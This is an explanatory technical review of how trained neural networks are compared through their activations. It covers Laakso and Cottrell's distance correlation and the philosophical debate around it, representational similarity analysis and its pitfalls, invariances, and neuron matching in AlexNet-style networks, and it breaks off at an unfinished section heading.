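# Comparing Trained Neural Networks by Their Activations: Methods and Reliability

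## What does it mean to compare two networks by their activations?

Comparing neural networks by their activations means feeding the same inputs to two trained networks, recording the activity inside each, and computing how similar the two records are. This can reveal differences that outputs alone don't show, since two image classifiers can give the same labels but arrive at them differently. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, list questions that such a comparison might answer, including whether networks of the same design learn similar things from different random starting weights, which layers correspond across designs, and how much the training data matters. Researchers have proposed several methods since 2000, starting with Laakso and Cottrell's sameness measure and later including neuron matching, canonical correlation,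 subspace matching, convex hulls and centred kernel alignment. The methods differ largely in which differences between two networks they count.

### Layers, neurons and the activation matrix

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, with one neuron producing each output number. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. An older one is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the last layer's output suits the task, without specifying what the neurons in earlier layers should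 respond to.

To compare two networks, researchers run the same n inputs through both and record the activations of one layer in each. For a layer of p neurons, this gives an activation matrix with n rows and p columns, called X for one network and Y for the other. The pattern of activity in the matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs. Each row of X must come from the same input as the corresponding row of Y. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement as typical in research that measures how well two systems agree, including research on brains. The columns don't have to correspond, and the two layers can have different numbers of neurons.

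In an image network, a convolutional layer applies the same c detectors (channels) at every position of an h-by-w grid. Its activations can be arranged in two ways, and the choice affects the similarity score. One can count every position of every channel as a neuron, which gives n rows and hwc columns, or count every position as a separate row, which gives nhw rows and c columns. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, use the second layout to compare the same layer in two networks and the first to compare different layers. The second layout works only if the grids are the same size, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

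### A pair of toy networks

We test every method below on two networks small enough to check by hand. Network A has neurons h1 and h2, network B has neurons g1 and g2, and both networks receive the same three inputs.

| Input | h1 | h2 | A's output, h1 − h2 | g1 | g2 | B's output, g1 − g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

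The outputs agree on all three inputs, although no neuron of A equals any neuron of B. Each neuron of B is one minus a neuron of A (g1 = 1 − h2 and g2 = 1 − h1). This is less contrived than it looks, because flipping the sign of a sigmoid neuron's bias and all its incoming weights changes its activation from a to 1 − a. The outputs agree because the ones cancel in the subtraction. Not every method treats A and B as identical, although it may seem that any sensible one should.

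### Rows as points, columns as vectors

Each row of the activation matrix gives one input's position in a space with one axis per neuron. Network A places the three inputs at (1,0), (1,1) and (0,0), while network B places them at (1,0), (0,0) and (1,1). It is then natural to ask which inputs are close together and which are far apart.

The columns of the same table describe neurons. The column for h1 is the vector (1,1,0), its neuron activation vector, with one entry per input. Raghu and colleagues base their method on these vectors. They reason that a complete description of a neuron would list its response to every possible input. Since nobody can write that down, they use its responses to a finite dataset. Any result therefore holds for that dataset, and a different dataset may give a different result.

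In the column reading, a layer is a set of vectors, and its span is every vector that can be made by scaling and adding them. The span matters because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of these vectors, and the span contains every pattern those sums can produce. Network A's span is all vectors with a zero in third place, and network B's is all vectors with a zero in second place. The two spans share only the multiples of the output, (1,0,0).

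Simple algebra connects the two readings. Multiplying X by its transpose gives XXᵀ, an n-by-n table of dot products between the layer's responses to each pair of inputs, one measure of how similar the layer makes them. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write this table as a sum of p simpler tables, one from each neuron's activation vector. In network A, for instance, inputs 1 and 2 have a dot product of 1, all from h1.

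Most measures first centre the columns by subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs. Viewed by rows, this shifts the whole cloud of points so that its mean is zero, without changing the distances between points. Viewed by columns, h1 in the toy pair becomes (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and h2 becomes (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). Centred g1 is exactly minus centred h2, and centred g2 is minus centred h1, so the networks now differ only by a swap and a change of sign. Both networks' columns also now span the same plane, which consists of all vectors whose entries add up to zero. Klabunde and colleagues advise some caution, because centring assumes that a constant shift makes no difference. This assumption is mild for most purposes, as the next layer's bias can absorb the shift.

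Three inputs are far too few for real use, because any two-neuron layer spans that same plane, whatever it has learned, unless its centred columns are multiples of each other. The spans of two such layers therefore agree automatically, so their agreement is uninformative. The same problem occurs in real networks when a layer has more neurons than the dataset has inputs.

Principal components describe the shape of the centred cloud. The first is the direction in which the points spread most, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. In network A, the first component runs along h1 + h2 and accounts for 75% of the variance (the squared spread), while the second runs along h1 − h2 and accounts for the other 25%. The toy network's output is h1 − h2, so it depends only on the smaller component. A direction's share of the variance is therefore not a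 reliable measure of how much the network uses it.

The large components do at least recur across trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They plotted the test images on the first two components of one network, coloured each image by its position in the other network, and found that the two arrangements were similar.

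### Why the weights will not do

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, so comparing the weights that training produces can be misleading. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change what the network computes, because every later sum contains the same terms in a different order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and counts the possible orderings. A layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶, and three such layers have 10³⁴⁹⁸. ResNet50, a widely used image network, has 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹, compared with perhaps 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

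Changes other than reordering can also leave a network's output the same. Suppose the next layer computes XW from the activations X and its weights W. If A is any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo), we can replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W. The layer then computes XAA⁻¹W, which equals XW. In the toy network, we could replace h1 and h2 with h1 + h2 and h2, change the output weights from (1, −1) to (1, −2), and get the same output.

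Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this change to trained networks. In a small network for handwritten digits, it left the prediction for every test image the same but altered the similarities between hidden states. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two inputs' activations, changed by 0.13 on average. Each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after had a mean overlap of 0.72. Cain reads this as 28% of neighbours changing, but the overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined, so the number replaced is closer to two in ten. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave almost the same overlap.

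This argument has a weakness, because Cain's linear map acts on activations after the nonlinearity, and an ordinary ReLU layer might not be able to produce the altered activations. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) work out which linear changes made before the nonlinearity a later layer can still undo. With a ReLU, the later layer can undo reordering combined with positive rescaling of individual neurons, while with a sigmoid it can undo only reordering. They tested this on a small image network by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point, and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell much more after a random rotation than after a reordering and rescaling.

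Other architectures allow more changes of this kind. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that transformers, the design behind current language models, produce the same outputs after any rotation of the main channel that runs from layer to layer, provided the neighbouring weights rotate with it. After using such changes to align two independently trained transformers, they could move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other with little or no rise in error. Weights can therefore be compared once they are aligned, and one of the alignment procedures that Ainsworth and colleagues use matches neurons by their activations.

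### Three invariances

A similarity measure turns two activation matrices into one score. It is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either matrix leaves the score unchanged. Three kinds of transformation matter most here, each broader than the one before.

| Invariance | Change to X | What the change preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Shuffle the columns | Every neuron's activation vector |
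| Rotation with uniform scaling | Rotate or reflect the cloud of inputs, and multiply all activations by one positive number | Angles between inputs, and the ratios of their distances |
| Any invertible linear map | Replace X with XA, for any invertible A | The span of the columns |

Rotation here includes reflection, so it also includes reordering the columns. After centring, the toy networks differ by a reflection, so a measure with either of the two wider invariances must treat them as the same. A measure invariant only to reordering may treat them as different, because no reordering of the columns turns h1 into −h1.

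The restriction to uniform scaling matters because every invertible matrix breaks down into a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation. A measure that ignores both rotations and the scale of individual neurons therefore ignores every invertible linear map. But ReLU networks do allow individual neurons to be rescaled, since doubling the weights and bias leading into a neuron and halving the weights leading out leaves the network's output unchanged. None of the three invariances matches that freedom exactly.

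Researchers disagree about which invariance a measure should have. Raghu and colleagues favoured invariance to invertible linear maps, because A and A⁻¹ cancel, as shown above. Kornblith and colleagues object that such maps can affect training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what a network goes on to learn, while a rotation does not, given the usual random starting weights. They also prove that invariance to all invertible linear maps makes a measure useless on sufficiently wide layers. Both sides have a point, but the first argument concerns what a later layer could extract, and the second concerns what training built.

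Which transformations a measure should ignore remains an open question. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) uses measures invariant to linear maps because they suit its theory, and explicitly says that they are not right in general. Sometimes a measure should not ignore even rotation. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes have meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright".

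None of the three choices removes every difference that has no effect on a network's function. If network A gains a third neuron with an output weight of zero, its output doesn't change, but X gains a column, and a measure may respond to it. Theiss and colleagues show that networks with spare neurons can compute exactly the same function while their tables of similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. They constructed these cases in networks with one hidden layer, and they also found conditions under which preferring the smallest weights restores a unique geometry. Still, a low score does not prove that two networks compute different functions.

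### Describing one network

Some of the methods below describe a single layer and need only its activation matrix. They measure, for example, how many dimensions the layer's activations occupy or how its classes spread out. Comparing these measurements between two networks is a weaker kind of comparison, because two layers can both occupy twenty dimensions and still arrange their inputs in entirely different ways.

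Invariance also matters when counting the meaningful components in a language model's activations. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a procedure that shuffles each column of the activation table separately to destroy the relations between neurons, then keeps the leading components that exceed what the shuffled table produces. Rotating the activations does not change the sizes of the unshuffled components, but it changes the columns and therefore the shuffled baseline. In a control that isolated this effect, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the model's function and the size of every component stayed the same.

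One reason to characterise a single network is to predict its generalization gap, which is its accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on new data. A classifier that gets 99% of its training images right and 92% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. Strictly, the gap is defined over all the data the network could be given, and *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) distinguishes it from the estimate researchers can compute on a finite test set. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) poses the problem of predicting the gap from only the training data and the network.

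We cannot tell from a network's training accuracy whether it has learned anything that generalises. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) includes an experiment on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The networks could only memorise the labels, and they did no better than guessing on validation images. With ten classes, guessing is right about 10% of the time, so a network that memorised every label would have a gap of about 90 percentage points between its training and validation accuracy.

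## How did Laakso and Cottrell measure sameness of content?

Laakso and Cottrell's measure came out of a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Paul Churchland had argued that the meaning of a mental state depends on its position in an activation space, which has one axis per neuron, so that states with similar meanings lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this explains similarity only within a single space. To compare two people's concepts, their spaces would need the same dimensions, and Churchland had not said what makes a dimension of one person's space the same as a dimension of another's. For example, if one artificial network has three hidden neurons and another has seven, a position in the first network's space corresponds to no particular position in the second's.

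Fodor and Lepore also objected that if each thought gets its meaning from its relations to all the others, then communication, language learning and scientific progress are impossible. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that relations fix meaning but argued that we can still compare those relations across networks. They proposed that points in two different spaces represent the same thing if and only if they have the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces. The two spaces then don't need matching axes, or even the same number of axes.

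### From distances to a score

The measure starts from the hidden layers' activation matrices, X and Y. Within each matrix, one takes the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between every pair of rows. This gives two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances, with the pairs in the same order:

d_X(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and d_Y(i, j) = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖, for all i < j.

The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when one list can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a cloud of points doesn't change the distances, and scaling it uniformly multiplies them all by the same number, so none of these changes the score. Other invertible linear maps can change it.

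In the toy pair, network A places the three inputs at (1,0), (1,1) and (0,0). Input 1 is therefore a distance of 1 from each of the other two, which are √2 apart. Network B places the inputs at (1,0), (0,0) and (1,1), which gives the same distances, so the correlation between the two sets is 1.

Other changes that leave the output unchanged do lower the score. If we double h1 in network A and halve its output weight, the distances become 1, 2 and √5, and the correlation with network B falls to 0.65. If we instead replace h1 with h1 + h2 and adjust the output weights to compensate, the distances are √2, 1 and √5, and the correlation is 0.94. With only three distances, the sizes of these drops mean little.

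Researchers already used cluster analysis to examine such distances. It joins the closest activation patterns first and then the closest groups, which produces a tree. In 1987, Sejnowski and Rosenberg had applied it to NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, and found vowels on one main branch and consonants on the other. Researchers could compare two networks by drawing a tree for each and looking at them side by side, but Laakso and Cottrell wanted a numerical measure of similarity and knew of no accepted way to compute one from two trees.

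### The colour experiments

They tried the measure on networks that sort colours. The data were spectrophotometer readings of 627 colour samples at 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres, and each network had to classify the samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. For the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell kept 12 of the readings and encoded the samples in four ways, which they likened to species with different sense organs:

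- The "real" encoding gave each reading as a number between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each reading as eight binary digits, for 96 inputs in all.
- The "gaussian" encoding turned each reading into a bump of activity spread over five units.
- The "sequential" encoding left out the spectrum altogether and gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, digit by digit.

In the sequential encoding, a sample's number carries some information about its category, because the samples were listed in order of colour. The first 115 were reds and the next 120 were yellows.

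For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden neurons, starting from different random weights. With 627 samples, each network yields 196,251 distances. These are far from independent, since they all derive from 1,881 activations, so an ordinary significance test on the correlation would greatly overstate its significance. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were also high, above 0.8 among the real, binary and gaussian ones.

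That second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the input encodings were already similar. When Laakso and Cottrell applied the same measure to the input patterns, the real and gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding was a hard test, because its input distances were almost uncorrelated with the others. Networks trained on it still resembled those trained on the other encodings, though less closely.

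The second experiment varied the number of hidden neurons from 1 to 10. It used only two encodings, the real one (now with all 61 readings) and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task. The others gave these average correlations:

| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of networks with 3 to 10 hidden neurons | 0.934 | 0.934 |
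| Hidden layers of ten networks with 5 hidden neurons and different starting weights | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Hidden layer and the network's own inputs (3 to 10 hidden neurons) | 0.232 | 0.333 |

The low figures in the last row show that the hidden layers did not simply copy the arrangement of the inputs. Training had rearranged the samples in much the same way whether a network had three hidden neurons or ten.

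However, the correlation between hidden layers across the two encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. The first experiment used longer training and gave higher values, which fits their explanation, but it also used different inputs. They nevertheless concluded that their measure is a "robust criterion of content similarity" that works however the inputs are encoded. They have good evidence that the number of neurons makes little difference, but their evidence about different "sense organs" is much more mixed, since the one encoding that really differed from the rest gave the lowest agreement in both experiments.

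Laakso and Cottrell published a longer article in 2000, and later accounts disagree about which statistic they used. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, writes that they ranked the pairs of samples by distance and compared the two rankings. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the distances themselves. The choice matters somewhat, because a distortion that keeps the distances in the same order doesn't affect a comparison of ranks. Townsend also repeated the full set of colour experiments and got similar results.

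### Is the same geometry the same content?

In 1998 Churchland called the result a "decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore's challenge, and he revised his own theory along the same lines. In the new version, which Shea quotes, a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the world, and no longer on its position along the axes.

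Churchland pictured this as a solid shape. Average the activations for each category to get a prototype, join the prototypes with straight lines, and two networks are alike if the resulting solids have the same shape. Townsend reports the formula that Churchland suggested for this, where AB is the distance between two prototypes in one network and A′B′ is the corresponding distance in the other:

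similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′).

Unlike a correlation, this formula is sensitive to scale. If one network's distances are all double the other's, the similarity is 2/3. Townsend found that the two measures can disagree and preferred the correlation.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had answered a different question. Each axis of a neural space is a neuron, and a position on it is that neuron's level of activity, whereas the axes of a semantic space are properties, such as how red or heavy something is. Even a perfect method for matching brain states across brains of different sizes would not show whether matched states mean the same thing, and Fodor and Lepore saw no argument from Churchland that they do.

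They also denied that content stays the same when a small space is embedded in a larger one. Suppose two people place rocks identically on the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light, but one of them also has a dimension for how animate things are and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. It would be odd to say that the two have similar concepts of a rock. This example is a stronger objection to Churchland's picture of fitting one space inside another than to the correlation of distances, because the score can fall if the extra dimension changes the distances by moving rocks away from other inanimate things and towards turtles.

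The gap between neural and semantic similarity is harder to close. In the toy example, network B has the same three points as network A but with inputs 2 and 3 exchanged, so the pattern (1,1) stands for input 2 in one network and input 3 in the other. The score is still 1 because the exchange doesn't change the list of distances. Distances alone can't show which of the two inputs a point stands for, so the researcher has to know which input produced which row.

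Shea defends a modest version of Churchland's programme that accepts this. He thinks Fodor and Lepore wrongly assumed that every hidden neuron carries its own meaning, so that adding a neuron must add a semantic dimension. In his account, clusters of activation patterns carry content, and networks with different numbers of neurons can form the same clusters. What a cluster represents depends on the task and the samples that fall into it, not on its distance from other clusters. So a high score is good evidence that networks that form clusters share content, if they saw the same samples and learned to give the same outputs. A low score is not evidence against shared content, because two networks can form the same clusters and arrange them differently. Calvo Garzón had raised that possibility as an objection to Laakso and Cottrell's test, but Shea thinks it shows only that the test is stricter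 than sameness of content requires.

Shea's account defends the measure but somewhat weakens the original claim. Laakso and Cottrell wanted geometry to constitute sameness of content, whereas in Shea's account sameness of content depends mostly on the shared samples and outputs.

Fodor and Lepore also objected more generally that similarity is a poor substitute for identity in a theory of meaning. If Nixon were in a coma on his deathbed, his condition would be similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" would still be false. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one. Similar things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which one, but a single correlation doesn't show which it is.

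Townsend found a case in which it matters. He trained small networks to recognise people from photographs, using one collection of 10 people with 8 pictures each and another of 15 people with 11 pictures each. For each pair of networks, he correlated the distances between activations for all the pictures, as Laakso and Cottrell had done. He then averaged the activations for each person's pictures into a prototype and correlated only the distances between prototypes.

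| Hidden neurons | Photographs | All pictures | Prototypes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 people | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 80 | 15 people | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 | 10 people | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 25 | 15 people | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks had high accuracy and a high overall score, but there was almost no agreement between them on which people resemble each other. There was also little agreement between them on how pictures of the same person are arranged, with an average correlation below 0.1 for the first collection and 0.23 for the second.

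A rough calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose each network puts all pictures of a person on one spot, so distances within a person are zero. Suppose also that the distances between people vary by about 15% around their average, and that this variation is unrelated in the two networks. With 10 people and 8 pictures each, about 9% of the pairs show the same person. The contrast between those pairs and all the others is enough for a correlation of 0.80. Any two networks that group the pictures correctly would get roughly this score.

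The colour networks also sorted their inputs into a few classes, so part of their 0.93 must come from the same contrast, though it may not be the larger part. Townsend trained many colour networks of his own and found that they developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of how colours relate. A network can pick up the natural order of colours from the spectrum, whereas learning to tell ten people apart gives it little reason to place any two of them close together.

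### Representational similarity analysis

Matching neurons is even harder for neuroscientists who want to compare a model with a brain, because nobody knows which of the model's neurons should correspond to which electrode or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes this obstacle and similar ones in relating different kinds of brain recording to each other. Its solution, RSA, takes the same approach as Laakso and Cottrell's measure. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, researchers represent a brain region by the table of distances between its responses to each pair of stimuli, and test a model by comparing the table it predicts with the measured one.

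This makes it possible to compare systems whose individual units can't be matched. The review *Representational maps in the brain* recounts an influential early example, in which Kriegeskorte and coworkers compared human brain scans with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Both data sets came from the inferior temporal cortex and were collected while the subjects looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. No monkey neuron has a known counterpart among the human voxels, but both data sets yield a table with one row and one column per picture.

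RSA is a family of measures, because the researcher chooses how to compute the distances and how to compare the tables. Euclidean distance with an ordinary correlation gives Laakso and Cottrell's score. Another common distance is one minus the correlation between two responses across neurons, which, unlike Euclidean distance, is not invariant to rotation. Centred kernel alignment, which The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the de facto standard in machine learning, also compares tables of this general kind.

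Some problems with RSA are specific to brain data. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found that the usual way of estimating activity from noisy brain scans adds spurious structure to the similarity table. Researchers comparing two artificial networks avoid this problem because they can read the activations exactly. The choice of stimuli is a problem for both brains and artificial networks.

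### Different systems that look alike

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built two systems that process their inputs in provably different ways, then looked for stimuli on which RSA would score the systems as similar. Each stimulus was a point in a plane of two features and belonged to one of four categories: birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles. The similarity between two stimuli depended on the straight-line distance between them in one system, and only on the angle between them at the origin in the other.

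The two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated when the stimuli were birds and bicycles, but the correlation was low when they were dogs and aeroplanes. Only the positions of the categories had changed. For example, categories near (3,0) and (0,3) are far apart and lie in different directions, so both systems separate them. Categories near (1,1) and (3,3) are also far apart but lie in the same direction, so only the first system can tell them apart.

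Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect". In further studies, they used existing recordings from primate and human brains to show that both effects also occur in realistic data. They also argue that misleadingly high scores are likely in practice, because the usual picture collections have a hierarchy of categories (animals divide into birds and dogs, for instance) that very different systems can pick up. Something similar happened with Townsend's face networks, where most of the score came from similarities in how the networks grouped the pictures.

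The two systems did arrange the birds and bicycles alike, so the RSA score correctly described the geometry on those stimuli. The error was inferring a shared mechanism from it. Dujmović and colleagues quote published work on brains and image networks in which researchers make this kind of inference. Their design also suggests a check. If the score changes sharply on new stimuli in which two candidate features are no longer correlated, the original stimuli were probably responsible for the agreement.

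### Equivalent systems that look different

The opposite error can occur too. Braun, Grant and Saxe showed in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal* (2025) that a network's activations can change in ways that preserve its function but alter its similarity table. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that a much more restricted change, arising from a symmetry in the stimuli, is enough.

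Their simplest example has four ReLU neurons that encode a stimulus direction on a circle. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the stimulus, or zero if the angle exceeds 90°. The four preferred directions are 90° apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ. If all stimulus directions are equally common, no rotation is better than another, and a linear readout can recover the stimulus exactly from any of them.

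The similarity table depends on the offset, φ. For test stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the dot product between the responses to neighbouring stimuli is sin φ cos φ (for φ from 0° to 90°). It is zero when the neurons line up with the stimuli and 0.5 when they lie halfway between. Rotating all the preferred directions together around the circle doesn't rotate the responses in the four-dimensional activation space.

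Laakso and Cottrell's score would largely miss this change on these four stimuli. The two opposite pairs are always √2 apart, and the four neighbouring pairs are √(2 − 2 sin φ cos φ) apart, which lies between 1 and √2. At any offset strictly between 0° and 90°, the four neighbouring distances are equal and shorter than the two opposite ones, so the lists of distances from any two such offsets have a correlation of exactly 1. At an offset of 0° all six distances are equal and the correlation is undefined. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect.

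The effect also appears in 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, trained on 180 rotated images of a single handwritten Japanese character. Each network developed its own offset. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity between two images 25° apart correlated strongly with the size of the offset (0.76), while the reconstruction error did not (0.03). Centred kernel alignment between pairs of networks fell steadily as their offsets diverged (a correlation of −0.91). A researcher who saw only those alignment scores would conclude that the networks had learned different things, although they performed the same task equally well.

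Adding neurons can eliminate the problem. In the circle example with n neurons, where n is a multiple of four, the similarity between suitably spaced stimuli varies with the offset by (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four neurons and about 0.025 for sixteen. But the formula assumes that the neurons are evenly spread and that each covers half the circle, and training doesn't always produce this arrangement. In some runs, the 15 neurons of a network lined up along only four directions, and a penalty on total activity silenced all but four neurons, so the variation returned.

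It is unclear how much this affects ordinary image models. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth fed rotated copies of an image to three standard pretrained models and found that the similarity tables depended on the starting angle. Those models learned to recognise objects in photographs, where objects are more often upright than upside down, so the starting angle may well matter for that task. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present the result only as proof that the dependence can occur in such models.

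## Can single neurons in one network be paired with neurons in another?

Laakso and Cottrell's measure doesn't pair neurons, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether two networks have similar neurons or only similar distances between inputs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights, then looked for counterparts of one network's neurons in another.

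Li and colleagues trained the four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each was a slightly modified AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012 with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. The networks classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly, so any internal differences had almost no effect on overall accuracy. In the convolutional layers, each channel counts as one neuron, and its activations come from every validation image and every position in the grid.

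### Matching and semi-matching

The method starts with a table of correlations, with a row for each neuron in a layer of the first network and a column for each neuron in the same layer of the second. Correlation ignores a neuron's scale, which suits ReLU networks because scale is arbitrary there. In practice, a conv2 neuron that responded to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar neurons in two others averaged about 27.

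Li and colleagues chose pairs from this table in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each neuron in the first network with the most correlated neuron in the second, and several neurons may share a partner. Bipartite matching uses every neuron exactly once and picks the assignment with the highest total correlation. Standard algorithms find this assignment quickly, without trying the huge number of possible assignments one by one.

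The toy networks have these correlations:

| | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| h2 | −1 | −0.5 |

Ignoring the sign of the correlations changes which neurons are paired as well as the score. If the sign counts, both methods pair h1 with g1 and h2 with g2, because −0.5 is higher than −1. The average correlation is then −0.5, and the networks seem to have nothing in common. If we ignore the sign, both methods pair h1 with g2 and h2 with g1, and the average is 1, the highest possible.

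Whether the sign of a correlation should count depends on the nonlinearity. In a sigmoid network it shouldn't, because flipping a neuron, as in the toy pair, needn't change the output. A ReLU neuron generally can't be flipped without changing the output. Li and colleagues looked for the highest signed correlation, which is reasonable because they used ReLU networks.

Li and colleagues also repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. It can detect nonlinear relations and doesn't distinguish positive from negative ones. In the toy pair, h1 and g2 share 0.92 bits, the maximum possible for them, while h1 and g1 share 0.25. To estimate mutual information for the real networks, they sorted 60,000 random activation samples into bins that each held 5% of the values, with an extra bin for activations at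 or near zero. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 stayed the same. This is reassuring about the strongest matches but gives little evidence about the weaker ones.

### Which features recur

Some conv1 neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, while the worst had a best partner at only about 0.3. The share of neurons without a good partner was much larger in later layers:

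| Layer | Neurons | Share with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

By this count, conv5 has worse matches than conv2 and conv3, although Li and colleagues describe conv1 and conv5 as the layers with the best matches. The safer reading is that matching works well in the first layer, fairly well in the second, and poorly after that.

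The features that recur in conv1 are mostly edges at particular angles and blobs of colour. The two pairing methods agreed for many neurons, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may have different numbers of neurons for the same feature. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

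### From pairs to groups

A neuron that matches no single neuron in the other network might still match a combination of several. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation in one network from a weighted sum of the activations in the other. They added a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights (the LASSO method), which drives most weights to exactly zero. If a few neurons predict the activation as well as all of them do, the relation is few-to-one.

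In conv1, a model that used an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 for a model with no penalty. In conv2, a model that used an average of 2.5 of the 256 neurons had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. Li and colleagues conclude that the first two layers mix a "local" code, in which single neurons represent features, with a "slightly distributed" code, in which small groups of neurons do.

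In conv2, a few neurons predict about as well as all 256, but neither set predicts very well. Under the strongest penalties, the errors in all five layers level off near 0.5, which is presumably the error of a model that predicts almost nothing. In conv3 to conv5, even the unpenalised errors were between 0.43 and 0.49, and Li and colleagues could not say whether those layers really differ between networks or whether the fitting had failed. A light penalty lowered the error in every layer, so the unpenalised models were probably not the best available.

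To find many-to-many relations, they used spectral clustering. They put the neurons of both networks into one graph, linked pairs whose correlation exceeded a threshold, and divided the graph into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The method uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links to place strongly linked neurons close together, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then finds the groups. One conv2 group had four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. Other groups contained neurons from only one network.

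Neurons in such a group respond to similar things, but the two halves of the group may not carry the same information. Subspace matching, a later method, tests this directly by checking whether each half can reproduce the other's activations.

### Are neurons special axes?

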